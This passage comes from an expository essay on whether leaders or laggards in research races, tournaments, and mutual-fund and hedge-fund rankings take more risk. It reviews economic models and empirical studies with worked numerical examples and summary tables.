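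A leader in a research race may not learn a rival's method for years, whereas a sailor can see the other boat turn. The firms in Cabral's model choose simultaneously, so the leader can only guess which path to copy. Cabral conjectured that the leader would pull away faster if it could see the laggard's choice before making its own, and that the laggard would have some protection against this if it could see the leader's choice first. A laggard that plans to leave the leader's path therefore has a reason to hide its plan and to prefer methods that take a long time to copy. The model also assumes that the leader can't fund both paths at once, but a rich leader could put a small team on the laggard's method and so lose less if that method turned out to be the right one.

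A leader finds it harder to cover several laggards on different paths than to cover one. Cabral noted that tactics are much more complicated in a fleet of boats than in a two-boat race, and suspected that the same is true of research.

Whether taking risks helps also depends on the number of prizes. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, studied contests in which a fixed share of the contestants win. When fewer than half win, a contestant improves its chances by making its results more variable or less correlated with the others' results. When more than half win, it should make its results less variable or more correlated with the others'.

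Imagine ten equally good laboratories competing for one prize. Nine use the same method and get nearly the same results, while the tenth uses an unrelated method with equally variable results. The tenth wins almost half the time, instead of one time in ten, because beating one of the others usually means beating them all. With nine prizes, it would miss out almost half the time instead of one time in ten. None of these laboratories is behind, so an unusual choice of method in a crowded contest is weak evidence that a firm is trying to catch up.

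### When catching up costs more than starting elsewhere

A laggard may also leave the usual path because following it is too expensive. In Andrews's race, two firms again compete on a ladder of quality, and each chooses both a technology and how much effort to put into it. The "standard" technology is more likely to succeed for a given effort, but it becomes more expensive for the follower as the gap grows, because the follower must first acquire the knowledge, skills and equipment that the leader has built up. The "crazy" technology uses none of these, so its cost is the same at any gap. A single success with either technology puts the follower one step ahead of the leader, however far behind it was.

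Suppose that overtaking the leader is worth $100 million. A year-long attempt by the standard route succeeds 40% of the time and costs $10 million plus $6 million for each step of the gap. The crazy route succeeds only 20% of the time but costs $12 million whatever the gap, so its expected profit is always $8 million. The standard route's expected profit is $12 million when the follower is three steps behind and $6 million when it is four behind, so the follower switches to the crazy route at four steps. Without the crazy route, the follower would have nothing to gain from trying once it was five steps behind.

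Andrews proved that once a follower switches from the standard technology, it doesn't go back until it has overtaken the leader. It also stops reducing its effort as the gap grows, because falling further behind no longer makes its position worse. The leader therefore can't discourage it by pulling away, and extends its lead only for the extra profit.

The crazy route also affects firms that are close together. If it becomes slightly cheaper, both firms work less hard when the gap is small, because falling far behind hurts the follower less and a big lead is worth less to the leader. Followers that are already far behind work harder and overtake sooner. As a result, the firms may spend less of their time on the crazy route, provided the change in cost is too small to alter the gap at which the follower switches.

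Andrews illustrates the model with a discovery in superconductors. In the mid-1980s, most specialists expected organic compounds to superconduct at higher temperatures than any known material. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, instead tried perovskites, a family of oxides, and found one that superconducted at 30 degrees above absolute zero, far above the previous record. Neither was an expert on organic compounds, and becoming one would have taken more and more effort as work in that field intensified. Andrews argues that this made the unconventional idea relatively easy to pursue.

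The explanation is plausible, but one famous success is weak evidence for it, because we don't know how many researchers in the same position tried something odd and found nothing, or how many leading groups did. Bednorz and Müller would also have chosen a different material if they had wanted to avoid competing with the specialists on organic compounds.

### When the weaker firm stays too long

Under some conditions, a weaker firm has reason to stay on the same path as a stronger one. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, modelled two firms that each choose between a traditional method and an innovative one. The traditional method succeeds at a known average rate. The innovative method is either faster for both firms or useless to both. Each firm can see what the other is trying, so every month without a success makes both more pessimistic about the innovative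 method. The two firms are level in progress, but the weaker one would take longer on average to succeed with a good innovative method.

Suppose the traditional method takes either firm ten years on average. A good innovative method would take the stronger firm two and a half years and the weaker firm five, and both firms discount the future at 5% a year. The stronger firm gives up on the innovative method when the estimated chance that the method is good falls to 25%. The weaker firm would give up at 50% if it used whichever method was faster for it at the time. Its actual choice depends on how much of the prize goes to the winner, which Das and Klein treat as the strength of patent protection.

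| Winner's share of the prize | Chance that the method is good when the weaker firm gives up |
|---|---|
| 50% (no patent protection) | 74% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 100% | 42% |

When the winner takes everything, the weaker firm keeps using the innovative method for about six and a half months after the traditional one has become faster for it. It benefits because its failures also make the stronger firm more pessimistic about the innovative method, and so quicker to abandon it, even though the stronger firm has the advantage there. When the firms share the prize equally, the weaker firm has no reason to discourage the stronger one, and leaves the innovative method early so that the stronger firm will continue with it for longer. In this example, the expected wait for a breakthrough is shortest when the winner gets 60% of the prize.

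This is nearly the opposite of Cabral's prediction, because the two models differ in how much luck firms share when they use the same method. In Cabral's race, two firms on the same path always succeed or fail together, so the trailing firm can't catch up by following the leader. In Das and Klein's model, the firms share only the uncertainty about whether the method works at all. If it does, either may succeed first, so the weaker firm can still win on the stronger firm's path.

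The prediction also depends on failures being visible, because a weaker firm's failures can discourage its rival only if the rival sees them. Das and Klein contrast their model with one by Akcigit and Liu, in which a firm that discovers a dead end may keep quiet about it because it benefits when its rival wastes resources there.

### Which untested method would a laggard pick?

A trailing firm that wants its success to depend less on the leader's needs a different method from the leader's, though not necessarily a new one. If the leader has switched to an untested technique, the old one may give the trailing firm its best chance. If the trailing firm does try something new, it should choose a method that relies on different assumptions, because a variation on the leader's method would probably fail for the same reasons as the original.

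A laggard that can't afford to catch up should look for a method that needs little of what the leader already knows. It doesn't matter whether the leader is also trying that method, or whether the two would fail together. A laggard with skills from another field might choose a technique from that field, however unlikely specialists thought it was to work. A weaker firm hoping to discourage a stronger one would choose the untested method that the stronger firm is already using.

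It is often hard to tell from the choice of method alone whether a trailing firm wanted to save money or to avoid depending on the same luck as the leader, since an unfamiliar method may do both. The firm's response to a change in circumstances would be better evidence. If the leader published its know-how, catching up would become cheaper, so a firm that had left because of the cost would have a reason to return to the standard method, while one that had left to avoid sharing the leader's luck would still have a reason to stay away. If the leader then adopted the trailing firm's method, a firm with the second motive would want to move again, perhaps back to the method the leader had just abandoned.

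## When do the models predict that the laggard plays safe or the leader gambles?

The prediction that the laggard gambles and the leader plays safe comes from a simple model of a contest with two contestants, one prize, fixed effort and a gap that both of them know. Many real contests lack at least one of these features. Economists have also modeled contests without them, and in several cases the leader gambles too or the laggard plays safe.

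### Gambling to save effort

Contestants in the single-round formula choose how much risk to take but not how hard to work. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) let them choose both and found that even equal contestants take excessive risks and work little. The more the result depends on luck, the less often an extra hour of work decides the winner, so both contestants work less, and each still wins half the time. Kräkel (2007), in *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players*, compares this to collusion. Hvide proposed giving the top prize to the contestant with the most moderate output, which removes the reward for gambling.

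An example shows how large a lead has to be before caution is worth the extra work. Suppose that winning is worth 30 more than losing, and that the safe and risky methods have standard deviations of 2 and 4. Effort that adds *a* points to a contestant's average result costs e^a. Each contestant sees the other's method before deciding how hard to work. Jacober and Santos-Pinto use these numbers for two equal contestants, but the calculation also works when one has a head start of d points. If S is the sum of the two variances, each contestant's effort in equilibrium costs

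30 · φ(d/√S) / √S

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The table shows what a leader faces when the laggard gambles.

| Lead | Leader's chance of winning, safe / risky | Cost of effort, safe / risky | Leader's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% / 50% | 2.7 / 2.1 | gamble |
| 0.5 points | 54.5% / 53.5% | 2.7 / 2.1 | gamble |
| 2 points | 67.3% / 63.8% | 2.4 / 2.0 | play safe |

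When the leader is half a point ahead, gambling lowers its chance of winning by one percentage point, a loss worth about 0.3, but saves it nearly 0.6 in effort. The leader switches to the safe method when its lead reaches about one point.

This motive depends on the rival seeing the choice of risk. Jacober and Santos-Pinto argue that their results also hold when contestants choose risk and effort at the same time, but a rival can't relax in response to a gamble it doesn't know about. A firm that keeps its research method secret therefore gets no such saving.

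In Kräkel's model, neither contestant has a head start, but one gains more from winning and so works harder. The other is the laggard because it is less likely to win. If their efforts are similar, more risk makes both work less, as in Hvide's model. If their efforts differ by more than one standard deviation of the difference in luck, more risk makes both work harder. The extra luck gives the laggard, which had almost given up, a reason to try again, and the leader has to respond. Both can therefore save effort in such a lopsided contest by playing safe, and Kräkel gives conditions under which both do.

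A laggard that judges the gap correctly will play safe to save effort only if the risky method changes the shape of the distribution of luck as well as its width. When luck follows a bell curve, a wider spread directly raises the laggard's chance of winning, but it may also lead the leader to work harder. Let z be the leader's total advantage divided by the standard deviation of the difference in luck. A small increase in that standard deviation hurts the laggard only if the leader's effort rises by more than z points for each point of increase. This can't happen in equilibrium. Kräkel suggested that it could, but at the values this requires, the laggard would do better with a different level of effort.

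If there is no limit on risk, the laggard in Kräkel's model takes so much that both contestants stop working and each wins half the time. The laggard may even be the more risk-averse contestant. Under one common model of risk aversion, a large prize is worth less to this contestant, so it works less hard. It then gambles as much as possible to improve its chances and avoid the work.

### One prize and many rivals

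In a large field, a contestant can be favored against each rival individually and still be likely to lose. Suppose ten contestants compete for one prize, with independent results that each have a standard deviation of 1. One contestant has an average of 1 and the other nine have an average of 0. The best of those nine will score about 1.5 on average, so the leader usually has to beat a score above its own average. It wins 34% of the time, and doubling its standard deviation raises that to 41%. Against a single rival, the same change would lower its chance from 76% to 67%.

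The contestants with an average of 0 also gain from risk. If all ten were equal, doubling one contestant's standard deviation would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 24%.

Gaba and colleagues' rule that risk helps only when fewer than half of the contestants win assumes symmetric gambles, in which a good surprise is as likely as an equally large bad one. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its contestants all have the same fixed average result, and each can choose any distribution with that average and no results below zero.

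In equilibrium, the highest result that anyone aims for is

average × n × (first prize − last prize) / (sum of every prize's excess over the last prize)

where n is the number of contestants. The table applies their solution to ten contestants with an average result of 10.

| Number of equal prizes | One result in ten is below | Half of results are below | One result in ten is above | Highest result |
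|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 39 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 10 | 19.98 | 20 |
| 9 | 6.8 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

With a single prize, contestants give up a guaranteed score of 10 for a small chance of an outstanding one, so a typical contestant ends up with almost nothing. With nine prizes, a contestant needs only to avoid being last, so contestants score slightly above 10 about three quarters of the time and occasionally do very badly. With five, most scores are close to either zero or 20.

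A penalty for coming last discourages gambling. If the single winner in the example receives 100 and the last contestant pays a fine of 20, the highest result anyone aims for falls from 100 to about 43. A consolation prize for the last contestant can have the opposite effect, even if the money comes out of the first prize. Suppose three contestants compete for prizes of $9,000, $3,000 and nothing. Moving $2,000 from the first prize to the last makes the prizes more equal, but second place is now worth only $1,000 more than last. The winner's share of the money above the last prize therefore rises from 75% to 83%, and contestants take more risk. Fang and colleagues describe this as a reduction in the "downside penalty".

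Risk-taking also limits what a sponsor gains by inviting more contestants. *Less competition, more meritocracy?* (Fang and Noe 2018) models a contest in which some contestants are strong and others weak, and each knows only its own strength. Adding contestants makes it more likely that someone strong competes, but it also leads everyone to gamble more, which gives the weak a better chance of beating the strong. Beyond a certain number of contestants, the two effects cancel out, and adding more doesn't improve the expected ability of the winners.

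### Knowing when to stop gambling

Seel and Strack's *Gambling in Contests* (2013) describes players who decide when to stop rather than which method to use. Every player starts with the same amount of money, which then rises and falls at random until the player stops or goes bankrupt. Nobody can see how the others are doing. Whoever stops with the most money wins, so a player who stops early avoids bankruptcy but will probably lose the contest. Players may continue even when the gamble loses money on average, because only their rank matters.

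In *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, Nutz and Zhang (2021) extended the model to contests with several prizes. They report that Seel and Strack found large average losses even when the gamble was only slightly unfavourable. In an example we can calculate from their equations, each player starts with 100, and each period of play changes that amount by −0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.

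| Contest | Average amount at the end |
|---|---|
| 2 players, one prize | 91 |
| 10 players, one prize | 47 |
| 10 players, equal prizes for all but the last | 98 |

The ten players competing for one prize lose more than half of their money on average, although the gamble loses only a hundredth of a point per period, because they keep playing for a very long time. Nutz and Zhang proved that players always gamble longer when the prizes are more unequal, and longest when there is only one. If the gamble loses money, a sponsor who cares about the average player should therefore make the prizes as equal as possible. A sponsor who cares only about the best result should offer a single prize even then, because the wider spread of results raises the top score by more than the losses reduce it.

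A bankrupt player gets whatever the contest awards for last place, as does a solvent player who comes last, so bankruptcy doesn't make these players cautious as it might a company. Results can't fall below zero, so a gambler who reaches zero can't lose any more.

### When failure costs more than the prize

A gamble is less attractive if failure destroys something valuable outside the contest. Let P be the value of the prize and K the value of a firm's other business. Suppose that the safe method wins with probability pS and the risky one with probability pR, but the risky method also has a chance q of ruining the firm. If a firm ruined in this way has already lost the contest, it should gamble only if

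(pR − pS) · P > q · K

The laggard in the first worked example was 10 points behind, and a risky method that lowered its average by 5 points raised its chance of winning from 8% to 17%. If the prize is worth $100 million, that increase is worth about $9 million. If the method also carries a 20% chance of ruining the company, the laggard should gamble only if its other business is worth less than about $46 million. A start-up with one product would take the gamble, while an established company with profitable products might refuse, even if both were equally far behind.

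The same reasoning applies to an outside option, which is what a contestant could get by leaving the contest. An offer to buy a lagging firm makes the firm cautious if the buyer would withdraw it after a failed gamble. If the offer would still stand, it protects the firm against the gamble's worst outcome and gives it no reason for caution. Similarly, a researcher who can return to a secure job has less to fear from a failed project than one whose career would end with it.

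This calculation assumes the firm cares only about its average financial result. Theories about how managers feel and behave when their firm is in trouble can predict caution or recklessness for other reasons.

### When the laggard doesn't know the gap

A company may know that it is probably behind without knowing by how much. Suppose the laggard's estimate of the gap is m, and its uncertainty about that estimate follows a bell curve with standard deviation u. Its chance of winning, as far as it can tell, is

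Φ( −m / √(sL² + sF² + u²) )

where sL and sF are again the standard deviations of the laggard's and leader's results. Uncertainty about the gap enters the formula in the same way as luck. The laggard might already be ahead, in which case a gamble would put that lead at risk, so it has less to gain from one.

In the first worked example, a laggard that knew it was 10 points behind would give up as much as 12 points of its average to raise its standard deviation from 5 to 15. If it still estimated the gap at 10 points but u were 15, it would give up only about 3.

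Uncertainty about rivals' strength can even lead a weak contestant not to challenge a strong one at all. *Skewing the odds* (Noe and Fang, 2015) studies contests with this uncertainty. When the difference between strong and weak is large enough, the weak choose results with little variance and never beat the strong.

Two contestants compete for one prize. Each is equally likely to be strong, with an average result of 10, or weak, with an average of 1. Each can choose any distribution of results with its average, as long as no result is below zero. In equilibrium, weak contestants spread their results evenly between 0 and 2, and strong ones between 2 and 18. A weak contestant always loses to a strong one but beats another weak one half the time, so it wins 25% of the time. If it tried to match the best strong result, it would reach 18 only once in 18 attempts and get zero the rest of the time.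 It would be giving up a good chance against a weak rival for a poor one against a strong rival. In this example, weak contestants don't try to beat strong ones whenever the strong are at least three times as good on average.

If the weak contestant knew that its rival was strong, it would have no reason to play safe. It would score zero nine times out of ten and otherwise be equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 20, which would win 5% of the time. The strong contestant would also gamble, spreading its scores over the same range, because if it always scored exactly 10, the weak contestant could aim just above 10 and win almost 10% of the time. A leader may therefore need to be unpredictable when a laggard can choose exactly what score to aim for, but few real methods allow that.

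In a laboratory experiment in *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2016), whether pay based on relative performance encouraged risk also depended critically on what subjects knew about their peers' strategies and results.

A laggard can also be certain about the gap but wrong. In Jacober and Santos-Pinto's model, contestants overestimate their own ability, and each knows that the other does too. Two equally able contestants can then both believe they are ahead. With the prize and methods in the effort example, both gamble if each overestimates itself by less than about 0.93 points, and both play safe to protect their imagined leads if the error is greater than about 0.96. Those who play safe also work harder than contestants who judge themselves correctly, as long as the error is below about 3.3 points, because playing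 safe makes the result depend more on effort.

Jacober and Santos-Pinto then gave one contestant more ability than the other. When the ability gap and the overconfidence are both small, both contestants gamble to save effort. When the gap is larger and the weaker contestant recognises it, the weaker one gambles and the stronger one plays safe, as in the usual pattern. A weaker contestant that is overconfident enough to believe it is well ahead plays safe. When an overconfident player faces an equally able one that judges its own ability accurately, the overconfident player never takes more risk than the other and sometimes takes less. Overconfidence about ability therefore weakens the usual prediction that the laggard gambles. A firm might also underestimate the risk of its method, but this model doesn't cover that.

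The table shows how each condition changes the choice of method, compared with a contest in which two contestants know the gap between them and can't change their effort.

| Condition | Laggard | Leader | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort is costly, rivals see each other's methods, and the gap is small | gambles | gambles too | Hvide; Kräkel |
| Effort is costly and the contest is very uneven | gambles if luck follows a bell curve; may play safe otherwise | usually plays safe | Kräkel; calculation above |
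| Many rivals compete for one prize | takes more risk | takes more risk, unless far ahead of the whole field | Fang and colleagues; calculation above |
| Prizes are more equal | takes less risk | takes less risk | Nutz and Zhang; Fang and colleagues |
| The last contestant pays a penalty | takes less risk | takes less risk | Fang and colleagues |
| Bankruptcy costs no more than coming last | gambles, even at an average loss | does the same, since nobody knows who is ahead | Seel and Strack, as described by Nutz and Zhang |
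| Failure destroys a valuable business or outside option | takes less risk | has a further reason to play safe | calculation above |
| The laggard is unsure of the gap | takes less risk | depends on what it knows | calculation above |
| Rivals' strength is unknown and the strong are far better | takes little risk and competes only with the weak | stays above the weak contestants' range | Noe and Fang |
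| The laggard believes it is well ahead | plays safe | plays safe if it also believes it is well ahead | Jacober and Santos-Pinto |

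## Do fund managers who are behind at midyear take more risk?

Economists have often tested the basic prediction on mutual funds, which pool investors' money, usually to buy shares. A fund's rank and the variability of its returns are easy to observe, and a manager who is behind at the end of June can quickly make returns more variable by buying more volatile shares. Economists treat the calendar year as the tournament because the press publishes fund rankings around the end of December and households use them to decide where to invest.

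### Why finishing near the top pays

Fund managers usually earn a percentage of the assets they manage, so they gain when investors add money, and the best-ranked funds attract the most. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) found that among US share funds from 1999 to 2022, new money increased the size of the top 5% of funds by nearly 12% over the following year. Inflows rose most steeply with rank within the top fifth. Chevalier and Ellison (1997) and Sirri and Tufano (1998) had already found that investors are quicker to join good funds than to leave bad ones.

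Economists call such a reward convex, meaning that a fund gains more by moving up the ranking than it loses by moving down. Suppose a fund near the top gains 12% in new money, a fund in the middle gains nothing, and a fund near the bottom loses 4%. A manager heading for the middle would do better with an even chance of finishing near the top or the bottom, because the average inflow would then be 4% instead of zero.

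Convexity doesn't always give a laggard more reason to gamble than a leader. If the reward jumps at a particular rank, such as the cutoff for the top rating from the research firm Morningstar, a fund above that rank could lose the higher reward by gambling. If the reward rises more and more steeply all the way to first place, the leader also gains from a wider spread of outcomes. Later models disagree partly because they assume different reward shapes.

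### The 1996 test

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented US mutual funds from 1976 to 1991. They divided each fund's volatility (the standard deviation of its returns) in the later part of the year by its volatility in the earlier part. Funds that were behind at midyear tended to increase their volatility more than funds that were ahead, and this difference grew as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance.

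Jans and Otten (2005), in *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*, repeated the test on British funds. In the test, as they describe it, funds with below-median returns up to a cut-off month are losers and the rest are winners. Researchers then split the funds again at the median volatility ratio, which gives four groups. If rank made no difference, each group would hold a quarter of the funds. If funds that are behind take more risk, losers with high ratios and winners with low ratios should each make up more than a quarter. According to Jans and Otten, Brown and colleagues found this pattern only in the later years of their data, from 1986 to 1991.

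The test counts funds, so it measures how often losers increased their volatility more than winners, but not by how much. Even a tiny imbalance can be statistically significant in a large sample. In Jans and Otten's British data, which contain 3,678 yearly fund records, the result would be significant if 51.6% of losers had high ratios instead of 50%.

A higher ratio among losers also doesn't show which group changed its behaviour, because leaders might have cut their risk while losers kept theirs the same. In an earlier draft of *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2011) noted that both groups in the 1996 study took more risk later in the year, and that losers increased theirs more.

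### Problems with measuring volatility

Half a year contains only six monthly returns, and a standard deviation estimated from six numbers is typically off by about 30%. With about 126 daily returns, the error falls to about 6%. The difference in risk-taking between losers and winners disappeared when Busse switched to daily returns in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2001).

Busse traced the discrepancy to autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's return to resemble the previous day's. If good days tend to follow good days, daily movements add up over a month instead of cancelling out. An autocorrelation of 0.1 makes monthly returns about 9% more volatile than they would be if daily returns were independent, even though daily volatility is the same. A change in autocorrelation at midyear can therefore look as if a manager chose to take more risk.

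Jans and Otten report that Goriaev, Nijman and Werker found autocorrelation distorts the tournament test less with monthly returns than with daily ones. Daily returns still give a more precise estimate of each fund's volatility, but Busse's result didn't settle whether managers who are behind at midyear take more risk.

Volatility also tends to return to normal after an unusually turbulent or calm period. If the market rises in the first half of the year, the most volatile funds will probably rise furthest and fill the top of the midyear ranking. These winners will seem to have cut their risk if their volatility then returns to normal, even though no manager chose to cut it. If the market falls instead, the volatile funds will be near the bottom, and the losers will seem to have become cautious. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, called this a sorting bias, because ranking funds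 by return also partly sorts them by risk.

Karoui and Meier (2015) argued in *Fund performance and subsequent risk* that the bias mainly affects tests that count funds in four groups. A regression can remove much of it by comparing funds that were equally volatile in the first half. In their regression, each extra percentage point of monthly volatility in the first half went with an expected change in volatility between the halves that was about 0.54 points lower. Funds therefore tended to lose more than half of any unusual volatility, whatever their rank.

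### Managers' trades and the shares they already held

A fund can become riskier without any trading, because the shares it holds can become more volatile. This is especially likely after the shares have fallen. Suppose a company has assets worth 100 and debts of 50, so its shares are worth 50. A 10% change in the value of the assets changes the value of the shares by 20%. If the assets fall to 80, the shares are worth only 30, and a further 10% change in the assets changes the value of the shares by about 27%. A fund that has done badly probably holds shares in many companies like this.

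Karoui and Meier tried to separate these passive changes from managers' decisions, using the holdings of 5,565 actively managed US share funds from 1991 to 2010. The change in monthly volatility was 0.6 percentage points lower for a fund at the very top of the midyear ranking than for one at the very bottom. Average volatility was about 5%. This fits the prediction, but the relationship was weak and reversed between decades. Volatility rose more for winning funds in 1991–2000 and more for losing funds in 2001–2010.

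Index funds, which copy a list of shares and have no reason to gamble, showed the same reversal, so the test is probably measuring something other than tournament behaviour. Individual shares also became more volatile after poor returns in both decades.

For each fund, Karoui and Meier calculated how volatile its December portfolio would have been if the manager had kept it unchanged. Changes in this figure accounted for 66% of the variation in how much funds' volatility changed. They also measured how much volatility the manager's trading added in each half of the year, compared with leaving the portfolio alone in that half. The change in this added volatility from the first half to the second had no detectable relationship with midyear rank.

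One finding partly supports the original hypothesis. Trades made before the end of June left funds at the bottom of the ranking with monthly volatility 0.5 percentage points higher than that of funds at the top. Karoui and Meier considered this small and suggested that some tournament behaviour may start before midyear. But it is almost as large as the overall difference of 0.6 points, so managers' trades may explain more of that small difference than their conclusion suggests. It is also uncertain whether falling behind led managers to take more risk, since some may have been near the bottom in June because they had bought risky shares that then fell.

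### Fear of dismissal

A manager who finishes the year badly may be dismissed as well as lose a bonus. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking*, studied how the risk of dismissal affects managers' response to a poor first half. As Karoui and Meier summarize the result, managers of poorly performing funds raised their risk relative to managers of successful ones when they had little reason to fear dismissal.

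The fear of dismissal can encourage either caution or gambling. Suppose a company dismisses any manager who finishes the year more than 10 points behind the market. If the gap stays the same after June, a manager who is 8 points behind will keep the job and so has reason to play safe, while one who is 12 points behind will lose it and so has reason to gamble. A study that combines both kinds of manager could find that being behind has no effect on risk, even if they all respond to their incentives.

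Managers may also compete for promotion with others in their fund family (the funds run by the same company), and Kempf and Ruenzi (2008) found tournament behaviour within these families. *Fund Family Tournament and Performance Consequences* found at least partly the opposite in Britain, where the managers with better earlier results increased their risk in the second half of the year. Melton, Zorn and DeFusco, in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found no tournament behaviour among global and international funds.

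### Models in which the leader takes more risk

Taylor (2003), in *Risk-Taking Behavior in Mutual Fund Tournaments*, offered an explanation for why managers who are ahead might take more risk. (This is not the Taylor who modelled research tournaments.) In the model, two managers each choose between a risky investment and a riskless one. As in Cabral's race, the leader wants to make the same choice as the laggard, while the laggard wants to choose differently.

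In this contest, the leader is more likely to choose the risky investment because it has the higher average return. Suppose the leader is 5 points ahead, and shares will return 4% more than cash on average over the rest of the year, with a standard deviation of 10%. If only the laggard holds shares, the laggard wins when shares beat cash by more than 5 points, which happens 46% of the time. If only the leader holds shares, the laggard wins when shares trail cash by more than 5 points, which happens 18% of the time. In equilibrium, the leader holds shares 71% of the time and the laggard 29%, and the laggard wins about 13% of the time. If shares and cash had the same average return, each manager would hold shares half the time.

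Jans and Otten used this model to explain their results for British funds. They found no consistent pattern over the whole period from 1989 to 2003, but losers increased their risk more than winners in 1989–1996, and winners increased theirs more in 1997–2003. Jans and Otten suggested that managers had read the 1996 American study, expected losers to gamble, and responded by taking more risk when they were ahead.

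The American data make this explanation doubtful. Karoui and Meier found the opposite reversal, with winners' volatility rising more in the 1990s and losers' in the following decade. Jans and Otten also counted funds in four groups, so the sorting bias could have produced a reversal as the market rose and fell.

Basak and Makarov (2010), in *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, reached a similar prediction using a model with many managers. Each manager can hold shares or bonds but can't borrow or bet against either. In the basic version, shares and bonds have the same average return. The new money a fund attracts rises more and more steeply with its lead over the industry average, so every manager wants to differ from that average as much as possible.

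Suppose every fund started the year with 100, and at midyear the average fund still has 100, with 50 in shares and 50 in bonds. Two managers, one with 110 and one with 90, want their results to differ as much as possible from the average fund's. The winning manager can hold 60 more in shares than the average fund by buying only shares, or 50 less by buying only bonds, and so chooses shares. The losing manager can hold at most 40 more or 50 less, and so chooses bonds. The winner's portfolio is more volatile, although both managers are gambling.

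Nobody expects managers to move entirely into shares or bonds because of such small differences, and Basak and Makarov found that relatively risk-averse managers would hardly respond to their rank. But in the model, a laggard that moves into bonds makes its own returns steadier while betting that the rest of the industry will fall, and the usual test can miss that bet. Busse had treated his failure to find that losers took more risk as evidence against tournament behaviour, but Basak and Makarov showed that a tournament could produce the same pattern.

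### When a lead is large enough to protect

In the model by Chen and colleagues, extra risk carries no penalty, all managers are equally skilled, and only the top fund wins. With at least three funds, all of them take as much risk as they can from the start. A fund that is behind at midyear can't add risk because it is already at the maximum. Only the leader may change its risk, cutting it to zero if its lead is large enough.

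A leader with one rival should protect any lead, but the more rivals it has, the further ahead it must be before it should play safe. If the rivals are all level with each other, the leader should play safe once it is ahead by about 0.5 standard deviations against two rivals, or about 1.4 against nine, and keep gambling if its lead is smaller. The standard deviation here is that of each rival's gain or loss over the rest of the year.

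The assumption that gambles don't lower average returns matters here. In their 2011 draft, Chen and colleagues pointed out that if gambles did lower returns, managers would use them only near the end, when they needed to catch up. Laggards would then increase their risk, as in the usual account. An able manager who began cautiously and was overtaken by a lucky rival could do the same.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on 58,419 yearly records, using daily returns from 1999 to 2022 and comparing each fund with others of the same investment style in the same year. The average fund's annual volatility was 20%. The top fifth of funds in the June ranking reduced their annual volatility in the second half of the year by 0.42 percentage points relative to funds in the middle. The bottom fifth also reduced theirs, by 0.34 points, which the model doesn't predict.

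Funds with larger leads cut their volatility more. Chen and colleagues estimate that a fund 10 points above the boundary of the top fifth would cut its volatility by 6.3 points more than other leaders. Such a lead is rare. The median leader was 1.5 points above the boundary, and the fund at the 95th percentile was 3.4 points above it. The same estimate implies that the fund at the 95th percentile would cut its volatility by only about 1.1 points more than the median leader.

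When Chen and colleagues split the leaders into smaller groups, they found that those in the top 5% reduced their volatility by about 2 points after June, while other leaders hardly changed theirs. Leaders also made larger cuts later in the year, when rivals had less time left to catch up. Both findings fit the idea that leaders try to protect their lead.

A return to normal volatility could explain part of this. Unusually volatile funds are likely to finish June near either the top or the bottom, so both groups would tend to become calmer afterwards. The regressions control for style, year and common market movements, but not for each fund's volatility in the first half. Chen and colleagues replied that the size of the gap mattered more for leaders than for laggards. This suggests that some of the leaders' caution was deliberate, but doesn't show how much of the two-point reduction was a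 choice.

### Hedge funds

Hedge funds can borrow and bet on falling prices more freely than mutual funds. Their managers usually earn a percentage of the assets and a share of the profits. Most funds have a high-water mark, which means the manager must recover earlier losses before earning a share of the profits again. A manager below the mark gains little from a small improvement and may want a large one.

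Earlier studies of hedge funds disagreed. Brown, Goetzmann and Park (2001) found that leaders reduced their risk while laggards changed little. Aragon and Nanda (2012) found that funds with worse midyear results increased their risk more, though this pattern was weaker in funds with high-water marks. Both results may depend on which funds report to commercial databases. Andrews and Gadgil, who work at the US government's Office of Financial Research, avoided that problem in *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (2024) by using confidential filings that large funds must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Their data contain 10,274 yearly records from 2013 to 2022.

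They found that the bottom fifth of funds increased their monthly volatility in the second half of the year by about 0.4 percentage points more than funds in the middle did, and the top fifth by about 0.2 points more. Average monthly volatility was 4%. Funds below their high-water marks increased their volatility by about 0.1 points more than other funds did.

Andrews and Gadgil concluded that no single period was responsible for the results, but their yearly estimates differ sharply between 2022 and the other nine years. In 2022, the bottom fifth increased their monthly volatility by 1.5 points relative to the middle, while the top fifth reduced theirs by 0.5 points. In the other nine years, the top fifth increased theirs almost as much as the bottom fifth did, by an average of 0.20 points compared with 0.24.

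Part of the U shape may be a statistical effect. Andrews and Gadgil compared funds with the same measured volatility in the first half of the year, but six monthly returns measure volatility poorly. Of two funds with the same measured volatility, the one ranked at the top or bottom is probably the one that is actually more volatile, because volatile funds are more likely to reach extreme ranks. Its returns will probably vary more in the second half even if its manager changes nothing.

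Other evidence in the study does suggest that managers changed their risk deliberately. Laggards whose investors could withdraw all their money within a month had the most to fear from another bad half-year, and they increased monthly volatility by 0.2 points more than laggards whose investors could withdraw none. Laggards also increased their leverage, the size of their positions relative to their investors' money, by 10 percentage points more than other funds. The change is small relative to average leverage of 500%, and losses raise leverage automatically unless the manager sells. Leaders reduced their tendency to move with the rest of the industry, which is another way to take risk with their rank.

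### What the extra risk does to returns

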